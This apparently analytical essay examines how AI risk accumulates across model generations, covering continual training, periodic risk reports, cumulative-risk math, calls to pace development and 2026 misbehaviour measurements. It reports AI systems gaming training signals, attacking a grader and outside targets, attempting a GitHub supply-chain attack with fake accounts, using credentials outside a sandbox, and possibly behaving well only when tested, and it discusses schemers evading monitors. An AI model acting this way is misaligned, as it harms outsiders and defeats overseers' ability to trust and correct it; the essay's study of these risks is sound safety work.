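If each customer's copy learns separately, a company with a thousand customers soon has a thousand models, and there may be no single model to test. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a general-purpose system after every change when it adapts frequently and separately for each user. They also worry that tiny differences between copies could grow exponentially, as in weather systems, and that a system could have several stable patterns of behaviour. They treat both as possibilities to investigate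 in today's systems. If either occurs, a thousand simulated histories that all end well wouldn't rule out another that ends badly. A developer can avoid much of the divergence by giving everyone the same updates, although Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

Continual training also blurs the line between a model and its successor. With separate generations, a model has to influence another network's training to pass on a hidden aim, but a model that trains on its own recent behaviour affects its own future simply by acting. Cursor's model Composer has already done this in a harmless way. Cursor used to discard training examples that contained invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make them deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures never counted against it. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits,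 because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written.

These are cases of reward hacking, not scheming, since they don't require any aim beyond a better score. But a model had in effect learned to control which of its failures reached the training process. Cursor noticed the second problem by monitoring live use, which suggests that the tests before each update had missed it. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than on simulated tasks, because users notice when the work doesn't get done. Users probably would notice that a coding assistant's edits were disappearing, but they would be much less likely to notice that safety research was slightly worse than it should have been.

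### Where it survives

Daily updates can improve a network, but they don't usually change its architecture. In *AI 2027*, even a company that trains Agent-2 every day needs a new system to use its breakthroughs in reasoning. Large pretraining runs also remain separate projects as long as they are worthwhile. The company in the scenario gives them up in June 2027 because computing power has become the bottleneck, so a company with plenty of it might choose differently.

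Feedback takes time too, however often the weights change. Cursor usually learns what a user thinks of an edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect this to slow down as agents take on longer jobs and users check in every few hours or less often. If a job takes a week, a model can't learn from its outcome in less than a week. A developer can run many such jobs at once and update the model every day from whichever have finished, but that feedback will be on versions several days old. So even if a model has no separate releases, Ord's generation time still exists as the delay between an improvement and the further improvements it makes possible.

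The delay could be long for some improvements. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that AI research relies on skills that nobody has collected data on. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he expects that a developer would need months of recordings before it could start, and that its first attempt to use them would fail. Davidson is more optimistic, because an AI that learns efficiently enough might need only a little real-world data. If Davidson is right, the loop could become short, though it would still take some time.

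Decisions to give AI more responsibility are often discrete as well. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain later deploys Agent-5 internally, gives it more autonomy in areas including lobbying and defence research, and releases it to the public after a safety case. The military then brings it into its own operations. Agent-5 is hostile to human control from the start, and each of these decisions increases the harm it can do. A board or a government could stop at each decision and ask for better evidence.

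But trust can also grow without anyone deciding to extend it. OpenBrain's staff are sceptical of Agent-3's strategic advice at first, but gradually become less so as it builds a good record. By mid-2028, Agent-5 officially needs permission for major choices, but the people in charge almost always give it.

"Generation" therefore remains a reasonable word for a redesign or a full turn of the feedback loop. But it can no longer be used to count distinct models whose motives somebody could check one at a time, and most safety testing depends on that use.

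### Testing releases or testing companies

Much safety testing is still tied to releases. METR published pre-deployment evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Such tests can stop a dangerous model from reaching the public, but they do less about models that a company is already using internally, a gap METR pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025.

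By that autumn, Anthropic had begun to tie its risk assessments less closely to individual models. Its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) analysed Claude Opus 4 in a way that could extend to later models with similar abilities and risks. It covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. In November 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) went further with a plan to periodically assess the risk of losing control at each company "as an entity" and combine the results into an industry-wide assessment.

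The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything. Each report covers all of the company's public models, and any internal ones that add significantly to certain risks, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. These scheduled reports now run alongside assessments triggered by model releases.

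If a model changed every day, a release test would miss all later changes. The company might also never have to repeat the test, because it could improve the model indefinitely without launching a new one. An assessment of the company is scheduled by date rather than by release, and it can examine things that change more slowly than the weights, such as who can alter the training data and whether anyone would notice. METR lists two exercises of this kind in 2026, in which staff spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and then at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities in both. Such findings would still be useful if the model changed the next day, although Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a monitor tuned to one version may miss what a later version has learned to do.

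Periodic assessment is slow. Anthropic's report of 14 August 2026 raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR published reviews of two of the report's sections on 20 October and 5 November. By the second review, 113 days had passed since the coverage date, and Anthropic had released Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. At Cursor's pace, a model would be updated more than 500 times in that period. Under the longest intervals the policy permits, a change made just after one coverage date could go unreported for about seven months, until the next regular report. A misaligned version could exist for a week, corrupt the data used to train later versions, and be replaced long before anyone took a snapshot to assess.

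Anthropic's policy partly fills the gap by requiring an extra report within 30 days of the company determining that an internal model poses significantly more risk than any model it has publicly analysed. This is the right comparison for gradual change because the baseline is the last analysis, not yesterday's version. However, the 30 days begin when Anthropic makes the determination, not when the model reaches that level of risk. Under continual training, no separate new model arrives to prompt an assessment, so someone has to remember to make one.

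Periodic reports also depend on tests of particular models. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR still agreed with the claim, partly because its own evaluations had since shown that Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough to pose a greater risk. If the model had been changing every day, that evidence would have applied to an old version by the time METR used it.

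The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that regulators could limit how far a deployed model may drift from its tested state before it needs a new evaluation. Pacchiardi and colleagues would add automatic controls that pause or reverse the learning when its direction becomes hard to predict. A drift limit would in effect bring generations back, because a new one would start each time the model crossed it. But it is hard to decide how to measure drift. A measure based on a model's test answers might not change at all if the model had begun to scheme. Tracking the internal mechanisms behind its behaviour could work better, but researchers don't yet have mature tools for doing that while a model learns.

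### What to count instead

Elapsed time is the easiest replacement because a year has an agreed length, and it lets forecasters state risk as a rate. But equal periods can contain very different amounts of change. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week in September 2027.

Counting capability gained solves that problem, but it misses changes in a model's motives that happen while its abilities stay the same. The coding assistant that gradually stops refusing requests may not get any better at coding.

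A company can easily log the number of updates, and a log would help investigators find out when something went wrong. But the number is nearly useless as a measure of risk, because a company can inflate it by making smaller changes more often, just as it can with a count of releases. Successive updates are also far from independent chances of failure, since a model that is scheming after one update will very probably still be scheming after the next.

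Decisions to extend trust come closest to what makes a generation high-stakes, and they give people an obvious moment to demand evidence. But counting them leaves out access that nobody granted, as when an OpenAI model got into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. Continual training adds a more basic problem, because giving authority to a model that keeps learning is a gamble not just on the motives it has now, as it would be with a frozen model, but on every set of motives it might acquire while the authority lasts.

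The best unit for a continually trained model is probably a grant of authority that expires. Suppose a company lets a model run research without supervision, but the permission lapses after 90 days or a rise of five points on Epoch AI's index, whichever comes first. At the index's old rate of 14 points a year, a five-point rise takes 130 days, so the permission would lapse at the 90-day limit. At the rate of about 27 points a year seen between June and November 2026, it would lapse after 68 days. The company would have to justify the permission again five or six times before March 2028, however many times the weights had changed.

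## How does risk add up over several generations?

Each time a company trains a new model, or renews an old one's permission to work unsupervised, it takes some risk of an irrecoverable failure. The math for adding up those risks is simple, but two people can put the same 5% into the same formula and get totals as different as 5% and 60%.

### One minus the product

Let p₁ be the risk from the first generation in a series, p₂ the risk from the second provided that the first did no irrecoverable harm, and so on. Humanity gets through n generations only by getting through every one of them, so the cumulative risk is

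P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Nobody has measured these probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that each is 5%. The total risk is then 5% over one generation, 23% over five and 60% over 18. The total for five is slightly less than 25% because each later generation adds risk only if nothing has gone wrong before it.

The risk per generation depends on what counts as a generation. Between 5 December 2026 and March 2028, developers might produce one new base model by the slowest count, or 18 releases at Anthropic's summer pace. If the whole period carries a 5% risk, dividing it evenly among 18 releases leaves about 0.28% for each. A common mistake is to apply the 5% to each release, which raises the total to 60% for the same 465 days.

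| Unit | Number by March 2028 | Total risk if each carries 5% | Risk of each if the total is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base model, one per 420 days | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Step of five index points | 4 | 19% | 1.3% |
| Release, one per 51 days | 9 | 37% | 0.57% |
| Release, one per 26 days | 18 | 60% | 0.28% |

A forecaster could believe that every release carries a 5% risk. The risk would then be 60% for the period, and also for a base model with 18 releases built on it. Either belief is coherent on its own, but they contradict each other.

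### A rate that does not depend on the unit

A hazard rate avoids the difficulty. It is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet, and it can change from moment to moment. If λ(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the cumulative hazard over a period is

H = ∫ λ(t) dt,

and the probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H). As Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. It makes no difference whether developers released one model that year or fifty. A generation with risk pᵢ contributes −ln(1 − pᵢ) to H, and these contributions add up exactly, which probabilities don't.

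We can also integrate the hazard over capability instead of time. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) does this for technology in general. It divides the hazard by dA/dt, the speed at which the level of technology A rises, and integrates over A. Written this way, H shows how much risk people face at each level of technology, and so how the total depends on the speed of progress.

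The effect of speed on total risk depends on the type of risk. State risk comes from being in a dangerous situation and builds up for as long as the situation lasts, while step risk comes from a particular event. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of state risk and the creation of the first superintelligence as an example of step risk. A company using a powerful model that might turn on it faces state risk every day, and it faces step risk when it trains a stronger model with unknown properties. Suppose the remaining generations carry a total hazard of 0.1 from each type, which gives an 18% risk overall. Halving the speed doubles the state hazard but leaves the step hazard unchanged, so the overall risk rises to 26%. Doubling the speed halves the state hazard, and the overall risk falls to 14%.

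Gan's main scenario shows how uneven the hazard could be. Its headline numbers come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal that offers them only as an example. They cover the period between an AI that can fully automate coding and one that dominates top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

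Gan assumes that three quarters of that hazard comes in the upper half of the capability range, and the fictional developer crosses it in the last three months. At one release every 51 days, fewer than two of about eleven releases would account for most of the danger. If the climb is instead divided into ten equal steps of capability, the first step has a risk of about 4% and the last about 26%. An average risk per generation would be a poor guide to any particular generation in this scenario, and a developer unharmed after the first fifteen months would still have most of the risk ahead.

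The AI Futures Project suggests that governments regulate risk by the month rather than by the model. Under its example rule, third-party assessors would hold each company to an existential risk of less than 1% per month. This figure assumes that such rules could reduce the total risk from 75% to about 40%, shared among three companies. A 40% risk is a hazard of 0.51, and dividing that by three companies and 18 months gives about 0.95% per company per month. If pacing stretched the period to 30 months, the average would have to be below 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that even 1% is enormous compared with what regulators accept in aviation, where the limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour.

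### When generations share a flaw

The product formula is exact if each pᵢ is conditional on earlier generations having done no irrecoverable harm. People assume independence when they use the same 5% for every generation, treating safe passage through ten generations as no evidence about the risk from the eleventh.

At the opposite extreme, suppose there is a 5% chance that a company's training method produces models that will seize control as soon as they can, and a 95% chance that it never does. If the method has this flaw, the first sufficiently capable generation causes the disaster, and otherwise no generation does. So p₁ is 5%, every later pᵢ is zero, and the total risk stays at 5% however many generations follow.

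The truth could lie anywhere between limits that hold for any pattern of dependence. Let qᵢ be the probability that generation i would cause an irrecoverable failure if it got the chance, judged without knowing how the others turned out. Then

largest qᵢ ≤ P ≤ q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ,

with an upper limit of 1 if the sum is greater. For 18 generations at 5% each, the total is between 5% and 90%. Independence gives 60%, so it isn't the worst case. The total reaches 90% if no two generations would ever both fail, as when exactly one model in a series of twenty is bad and nobody knows which.

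*Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper about AI in markets for expert services, splits an AI's errors into a common part and an idiosyncratic part, and the same split works here. If c is the probability of a flaw that all generations share, and s is each generation's separate risk when there is no such flaw, then

P = c + (1 − c)[1 − (1 − s)ⁿ].

If each generation's overall risk stays at 5% and the shared flaw accounts for half of it, the total risk over 18 generations is 39%, compared with 60% without a shared flaw. If the flaw accounts for four fifths, the total is 20%.

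There is some evidence about how similar models' failures are, but it comes from wrong answers to questions, not from scheming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They agreed more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, and also if both were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities rise, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

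A model may answer the same question differently each time, so comparing single attempts could make two models look more or less alike than they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore had every model answer each question five times and compared all the pairs of attempts.

If motives are correlated across models the way exam errors are, successive models from one company are about the least independent series anyone could choose, and the total risk is well below the figure calculated by treating each generation as an equal, independent risk. But a hidden aim could also arise from an accident in one training run, and exam errors are weak evidence of how often that happens.

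Correlation between generations lowers the total risk by leaving fewer separate chances for disaster, but each chance is worse when a model is also similar to its monitor. *Great Models Think Alike* warns that people may come to rely more on AI oversight just as models' blind spots become more alike.

Some disasters result from the combined effects of several generations. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden, decisive catastrophe with a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken institutions and public trust until society can't recover. Suppose five generations each slightly erode people's ability to oversee AI, and the sixth makes the damage irreversible. The formula can still assign the failure to the sixth generation, but the sixth would have been harmless without the others. Someone who assessed each generation on its own would have put its risk near zero.

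### Being unsure of the risk

Uncertainty about the risk per generation lowers the cumulative risk when the average risk per generation stays the same. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% in every generation or 9% in every generation, for an average of 5%. Over ten generations, the cumulative risk is 10% in the first case and 61% in the second, for an average of 35%. If the risk were known to be 5% per generation, the cumulative risk would be 40%.

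A disaster can happen only once, so raising the risk per generation from 5% to 9% adds less to the total risk than lowering it to 1% takes away. At 9%, many of the expected failures would come after an earlier one had already decided the outcome. The shared flaw is the extreme case, with a 5% chance that the risk is 100% and a 95% chance that it is zero.

Real estimates differ more widely than 1% and 9%. Gan cites 75% from the AI Futures Project, 25% from a forecasting group for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. These figures cover different periods and perhaps different events, but if each is spread evenly over ten generations, 75% is about 13% per generation and 5% is about 0.5%. The average of such per-generation estimates is a reasonable guide to the next generation's risk, but applying it to all ten generations would overstate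 the total.

### When the risk falls

The risk per generation might also change as developers learn. If it starts at 5% and halves every generation, the total risk is 9.4% over five generations and about 9.7% over infinitely many, so nearly all the danger is in the first few. If it starts at only 1% but doubles every generation, the total over five generations is 28%, about three times the risk of the endless series that started at 5%.

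Falling risk isn't always enough. If the nth generation carries a risk of 5%/n, the risk shrinks toward zero, but the total still approaches 100%. The general condition is that, provided no single generation is certain to fail, humanity has some chance of surviving an endless series if and only if

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …

adds up to a finite number. The halving series adds up to 10%. The series 5%, 2.5%, 1.67%, 1.25% and so on grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the continuous version, in which long-run survival is possible only if the hazard rate has a finite integral. Roughly, the world has to be on course to keep getting safer.

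Like Ord's condition for a singularity, this condition concerns what happens in the infinite limit and has little bearing on the next few years. If generation n carries a risk of 5%/n, the total risk over 18 generations is only 16%, and it would take more than half a million generations to reach 50%. For any number of generations that could fit before the 2030s, 5%/n is far better than a constant 5%, even though both eventually lead to certain failure. The condition matters more for deciding when the transition is resolved, because the total remaining risk must then be very small.

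Risk can also add up under a permanent cap on AI. If the models in use carried a constant hazard of 1% a year, the chance of disaster would reach 50% in about 70 years, even with no new generations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that permanent stagnation at any positive state risk makes catastrophe inevitable.

How quickly the risk declines can therefore matter more than how many generations remain. In Gan's scenario, capability raises the hazard, while safety knowledge lowers the hazard of every later model. At the usual level of safety research, a month's work removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so the hazard would halve every eight months if capability stayed constant. But capability grows, so the monthly hazard, which starts at only 0.0047, has reached 1.20 by the time the period ends. Without safety research, the final hazard would be nearly five times as high.

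### Many small steps or a few large ones

If developers are going to reach some level of capability anyway, they might do so in many small jumps or a few large ones. Suppose that a jump of size d carries a risk of c × dᵏ, where c and k are constants. Crossing a total distance D in n equal steps makes each step D/n long, and as long as the risks are small they roughly add up, giving

n × c × (D/n)ᵏ = c × Dᵏ × n^(1 − k).

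If k is greater than 1, taking more steps reduces the total risk. If k is 1, the number of steps makes no difference, and if k is less than 1, more steps increase the risk. The following totals assume, for illustration, that a single jump across the whole distance would carry a 10% risk.

| k | One step | Four steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
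| 0.5 | 10% | 19% | 27% |
| 0 (a fixed risk per step) | 10% | 34% | 65% |

The best reason to expect k to exceed 1 is that weaker overseers can follow a slightly stronger model but not a vastly stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a contest between overseer and model, each with a rating like a chess player's. It then studies a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. With a gap of 400 rating points, the process succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game but only 10% in a game about code with hidden backdoors. Success rates fell further for stronger systems.

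A chain can also fail at any of its steps. If an overseer succeeds half the time across a wide gap, splitting the gap into two equal steps helps only if each step succeeds more than 71% of the time. Engels found that each situation has a best number of steps, so adding more isn't always safer.

A fixed risk per training run gives a similar result. Every run might give the model a new hidden aim, and staff might misconfigure a safeguard or skip a test for any new model, even one barely more capable than the last. Suppose k is 2, a single jump would carry a 10% risk because of its size, and every run adds another 0.1%. The total risk is lowest with ten steps, at about 2%. If every run adds 1% instead, the total is lowest with three steps, at about 6%, and ten steps would raise it to about 11%. Frequent releases could therefore be safer or more dangerous than rare ones, depending on the size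 of the fixed risk, which nobody has measured.

In some models, step size doesn't affect total risk. Gan assumes that the risk per unit of capability gained doesn't depend on the pace of progress, which is the case where k equals 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a similar model by the economist Charles Jones, in which developing new technology is like Russian roulette. Each experiment carries its own risk, so doing the experiments sooner changes the date of a disaster but not its probability. Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to some power. Speeding up increases total risk if the power is above 1 and reduces it if the power is below 1. If generations arrive at fixed intervals, faster progress means larger steps, and this power is the same as k.

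The step-size formula also assumes that developers will go the whole distance. Small steps have a further advantage if people are willing to stop. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues that with dangerous technologies that can't be undone, restraint today preserves the option of halting tomorrow, if people have learned by then that going further is too dangerous. Suppose each of ten steps carries a 1% risk of disaster, and half of all disasters would give a clear warning one step ahead. Even with k equal to 1, small steps would then roughly halve the total risk, but only for a developer who heeded the warnings.

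### The call to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

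Amodei thought that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 they were worth studying, and he argued that an extra year or two, if researchers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
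- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states.

*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reported that Elon Musk and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman agreed with Amodei. KSL noted that Amodei urged the slowdown while METR was still inside Anthropic, collecting the data that would show its progress had doubled.

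The main purpose of slowing down in this way is to give safety work more time between steps, so that each pᵢ is lower. It need not mean fewer generations or smaller steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people train, inspect and hold back their models. This is a good objection to multiplying the same 5% eighteen times, but the product formula works equally well when people's choices change the risks.

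Amodei's essay also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic would begin with 14 days as a voluntary experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculated that if six generations remained before Anthropic lost the ability to stop its AI, the waits would add up to only 84 days. He compared the plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, when the driver ought to stop. He recognised that even 84 days is generous, because it assumes no progress during the waits, whereas a company could continue its research with the previous model.

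In Gan's scenario, if capability actually stood still for 84 days while safety research continued as usual, the research would remove about 21% of the hazard that remained afterward. Six waits of 75 days would remove about 72%. But Gan chose the productivity of safety research to reproduce the AI Futures Project's guess that pacing could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, so these rough figures follow from that guess and are not separate evidence for it.

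The outcome therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Gan considers a government that promises to keep the hazard across all companies below 0.0492 a month and to delay no milestone by more than a year. By the end, the unprotected hazard would be about 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. That would take at least 17 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy would let the government keep both promises.

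Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, doubts that a year or two would be enough to achieve this and thinks it would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would probably also need an international agreement.

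Trammell and Aschenbrenner provide the main argument against slowing down. If the danger comes mostly from being at a risky level of technology, slowing down prolongs the time spent at that level. Faster growth also makes a society richer, and so more willing to pay for safety. In a 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

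But their result assumes that technology speeds up across the board and that governments respond sensibly. They also give an example in which speeding up is disastrous, because safety measures improve with time and not with technology. Suppose the hazard starts at 5% a year and equals the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed (plus one year). If technology grows in proportion to the square root of time, the total risk is under 10% forever. If it grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1.5, catastrophe is certain. Amodei's case for pacing assumes that AI safety also improves, at least partly, with time and not with technology. That seems plausible for work that people have to do and understand, and less plausible for work that more capable AI could speed up.

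People who favour slowing down disagree about when to do it. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the process, when the danger is greatest and smarter AI systems can help with alignment. It criticises fixed limits on research computing power because they mostly add time while AI is less capable. Gan agrees that later research may be more productive, but points out that earlier research protects more of the generations that follow, and that a late pause can't undo a risk already taken.

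### What a run of safe generations shows

If several generations pass without disaster, people may reasonably conclude that the risk was lower than they feared. Bayes' rule shows by how much. Take the even chance that every generation carries a 1% risk or a 9% risk. After n safe generations, the probability that the risk is 9% is

0.91ⁿ / (0.91ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ).

Suppose a series of models is equally likely to have a 1% or a 9% risk in every generation, so the first generation's expected risk is 5%. Ten safe generations lower the probability that the series has the 9% risk from 50% to about 30%, and the next generation's expected risk falls to 3.4%. After 18 safe generations, it is 2.4%. A safe record lowers the estimate slowly because even a series with a 9% risk would get through ten generations 39% of the time.

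Someone with no idea of the risk might start by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n safe generations, they would put the next generation's risk at 1/(n + 2), which falls to 5% after 18 safe generations and 1% after 98. The transition would be over before they could establish from the record alone that the risk is low.

Only high-stakes generations belong in the calculation, and under the lower threshold for "high-stakes", the first may have arrived in 2026. GPT-3.5 caused no irrecoverable loss of control, but it couldn't have done so whatever its motives were, so its record is not evidence about what a more capable model would do. Each new generation also differs from the last in ways that may affect its risk, which makes the record of past generations even less relevant.

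A schemer makes the inference much weaker. Start with Carlsmith's 25%, and suppose that it applies to a whole series of models from one company. Let w be the probability that a scheming model gets through its generation without giving itself away, and assume that an honest one always does. After n generations with no sign of trouble, the probability of scheming is

0.25wⁿ / (0.25wⁿ + 0.75).

If a schemer would give itself away in one generation out of five, w is 0.8, and the probability falls to 10% after five quiet generations and 3% after ten. If it would give itself away in only one generation out of a hundred, the probability is still 23% after ten. If it would always wait until it was strong enough to win, w is 1 until then, and the quiet generations are no evidence.

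A good safety record could increase the danger. Developers who have seen ten safe generations will probably trust the eleventh with more responsibility, and a patient, scheming model would behave well until it had that responsibility.

The AI Futures Project concludes that when a single failure is irreversible, assessors have to estimate the risk in advance. To do this, they need evidence from failures that people can survive. A model that takes forbidden actions in 1% of tasks has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 300 tasks, so researchers can measure its behaviour and compare it with its predecessor's. A scheming model might hide these smaller failures too, but it would have to hide every one.

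## Is misbehaviour falling from one generation to the next?

Researchers can give successive models the same opportunities to do something forbidden but not catastrophic, and count how often each model does it. If the count keeps falling, the risk per generation might be falling too. Several groups made such comparisons in 2026, and the most thorough comparison came after an attack on a real person's software.

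### The attack on GitHub and its replay

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic offers Mythos models to vetted users and sells the same models to everyone, with stricter safeguards, under the name Fable. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had turned the safeguards off and deliberately left a real internet connection on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

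In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted the code to a stranger's project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character.

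*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the episode without internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of the work so far with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and let the model continue. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did in 3 of 25 runs.

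They then generated 100 new simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 200 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 500 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 300 | 0.3% |
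| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 300 | 32% |

Misbehaviour rose sharply and then fell sharply across Anthropic's models, while each OpenAI model misbehaved more than the one before. Anthropic's improvement looks largest if the series starts with Mythos 5.

The models' awareness of being tested makes both trends harder to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models suspected this much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether they were better behaved or better at recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave better on the real internet. Its attacks still went beyond what the task allowed.

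A low rate can also reflect a lack of skill. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1, Sol and Astra held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to register an account. GPT-5.5's perfect score is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, and part of the rise in the rate from GPT-5.5 to Astra may come from greater ability rather than different motives.

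### How much the choice of test matters

Anthropic found that its own models had attacked real systems in four other incidents during hacking tests. To study them, it built a similar simulated task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In the British scenarios, Opus 5 attacked in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Mythos 5 did worst in both tests, but its rate of misbehaviour was less than three times that of its successors in Anthropic's test and at least sixty times theirs in the British one.

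Whether a model carries out an attack seems to depend a great deal on the point at which it takes over the task. In the British replay of the original incident, the attack was already under way, and Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and even GPT-5.5 often continued it. Anthropic replayed the same incident from one point in the record, and Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

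UK AISI found a similar gap between starting and continuing when it tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage by Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 or an early version of Opus 4.5, though it cautioned that a model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. In a later round, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 sabotaged anything unprompted. But when UK AISI placed models in the middle of a sabotage attempt, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

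These rates don't fall steadily either. Mythos Preview was more capable than the two 4.6 models but did worse, while Opus 4.7, released shortly afterwards, did best. Models did clearly become more willing to help with safety research between rounds, with earlier ones often refusing and Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never doing so.

### One test, three generations of Mythos

The longest series on a single measure comes from Anthropic's own testing. The company put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could not be solved inside it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking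 behavior* (2026). The rates for the less capable Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 were 5.1% and 3.3%.

That is a 92% fall in five months, while capability rose. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than any other recent Claude model to suspect that it was being tested. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to estimate how often it treats a situation as a test and lets that influence a choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The estimates were 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's system card gives little indication of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

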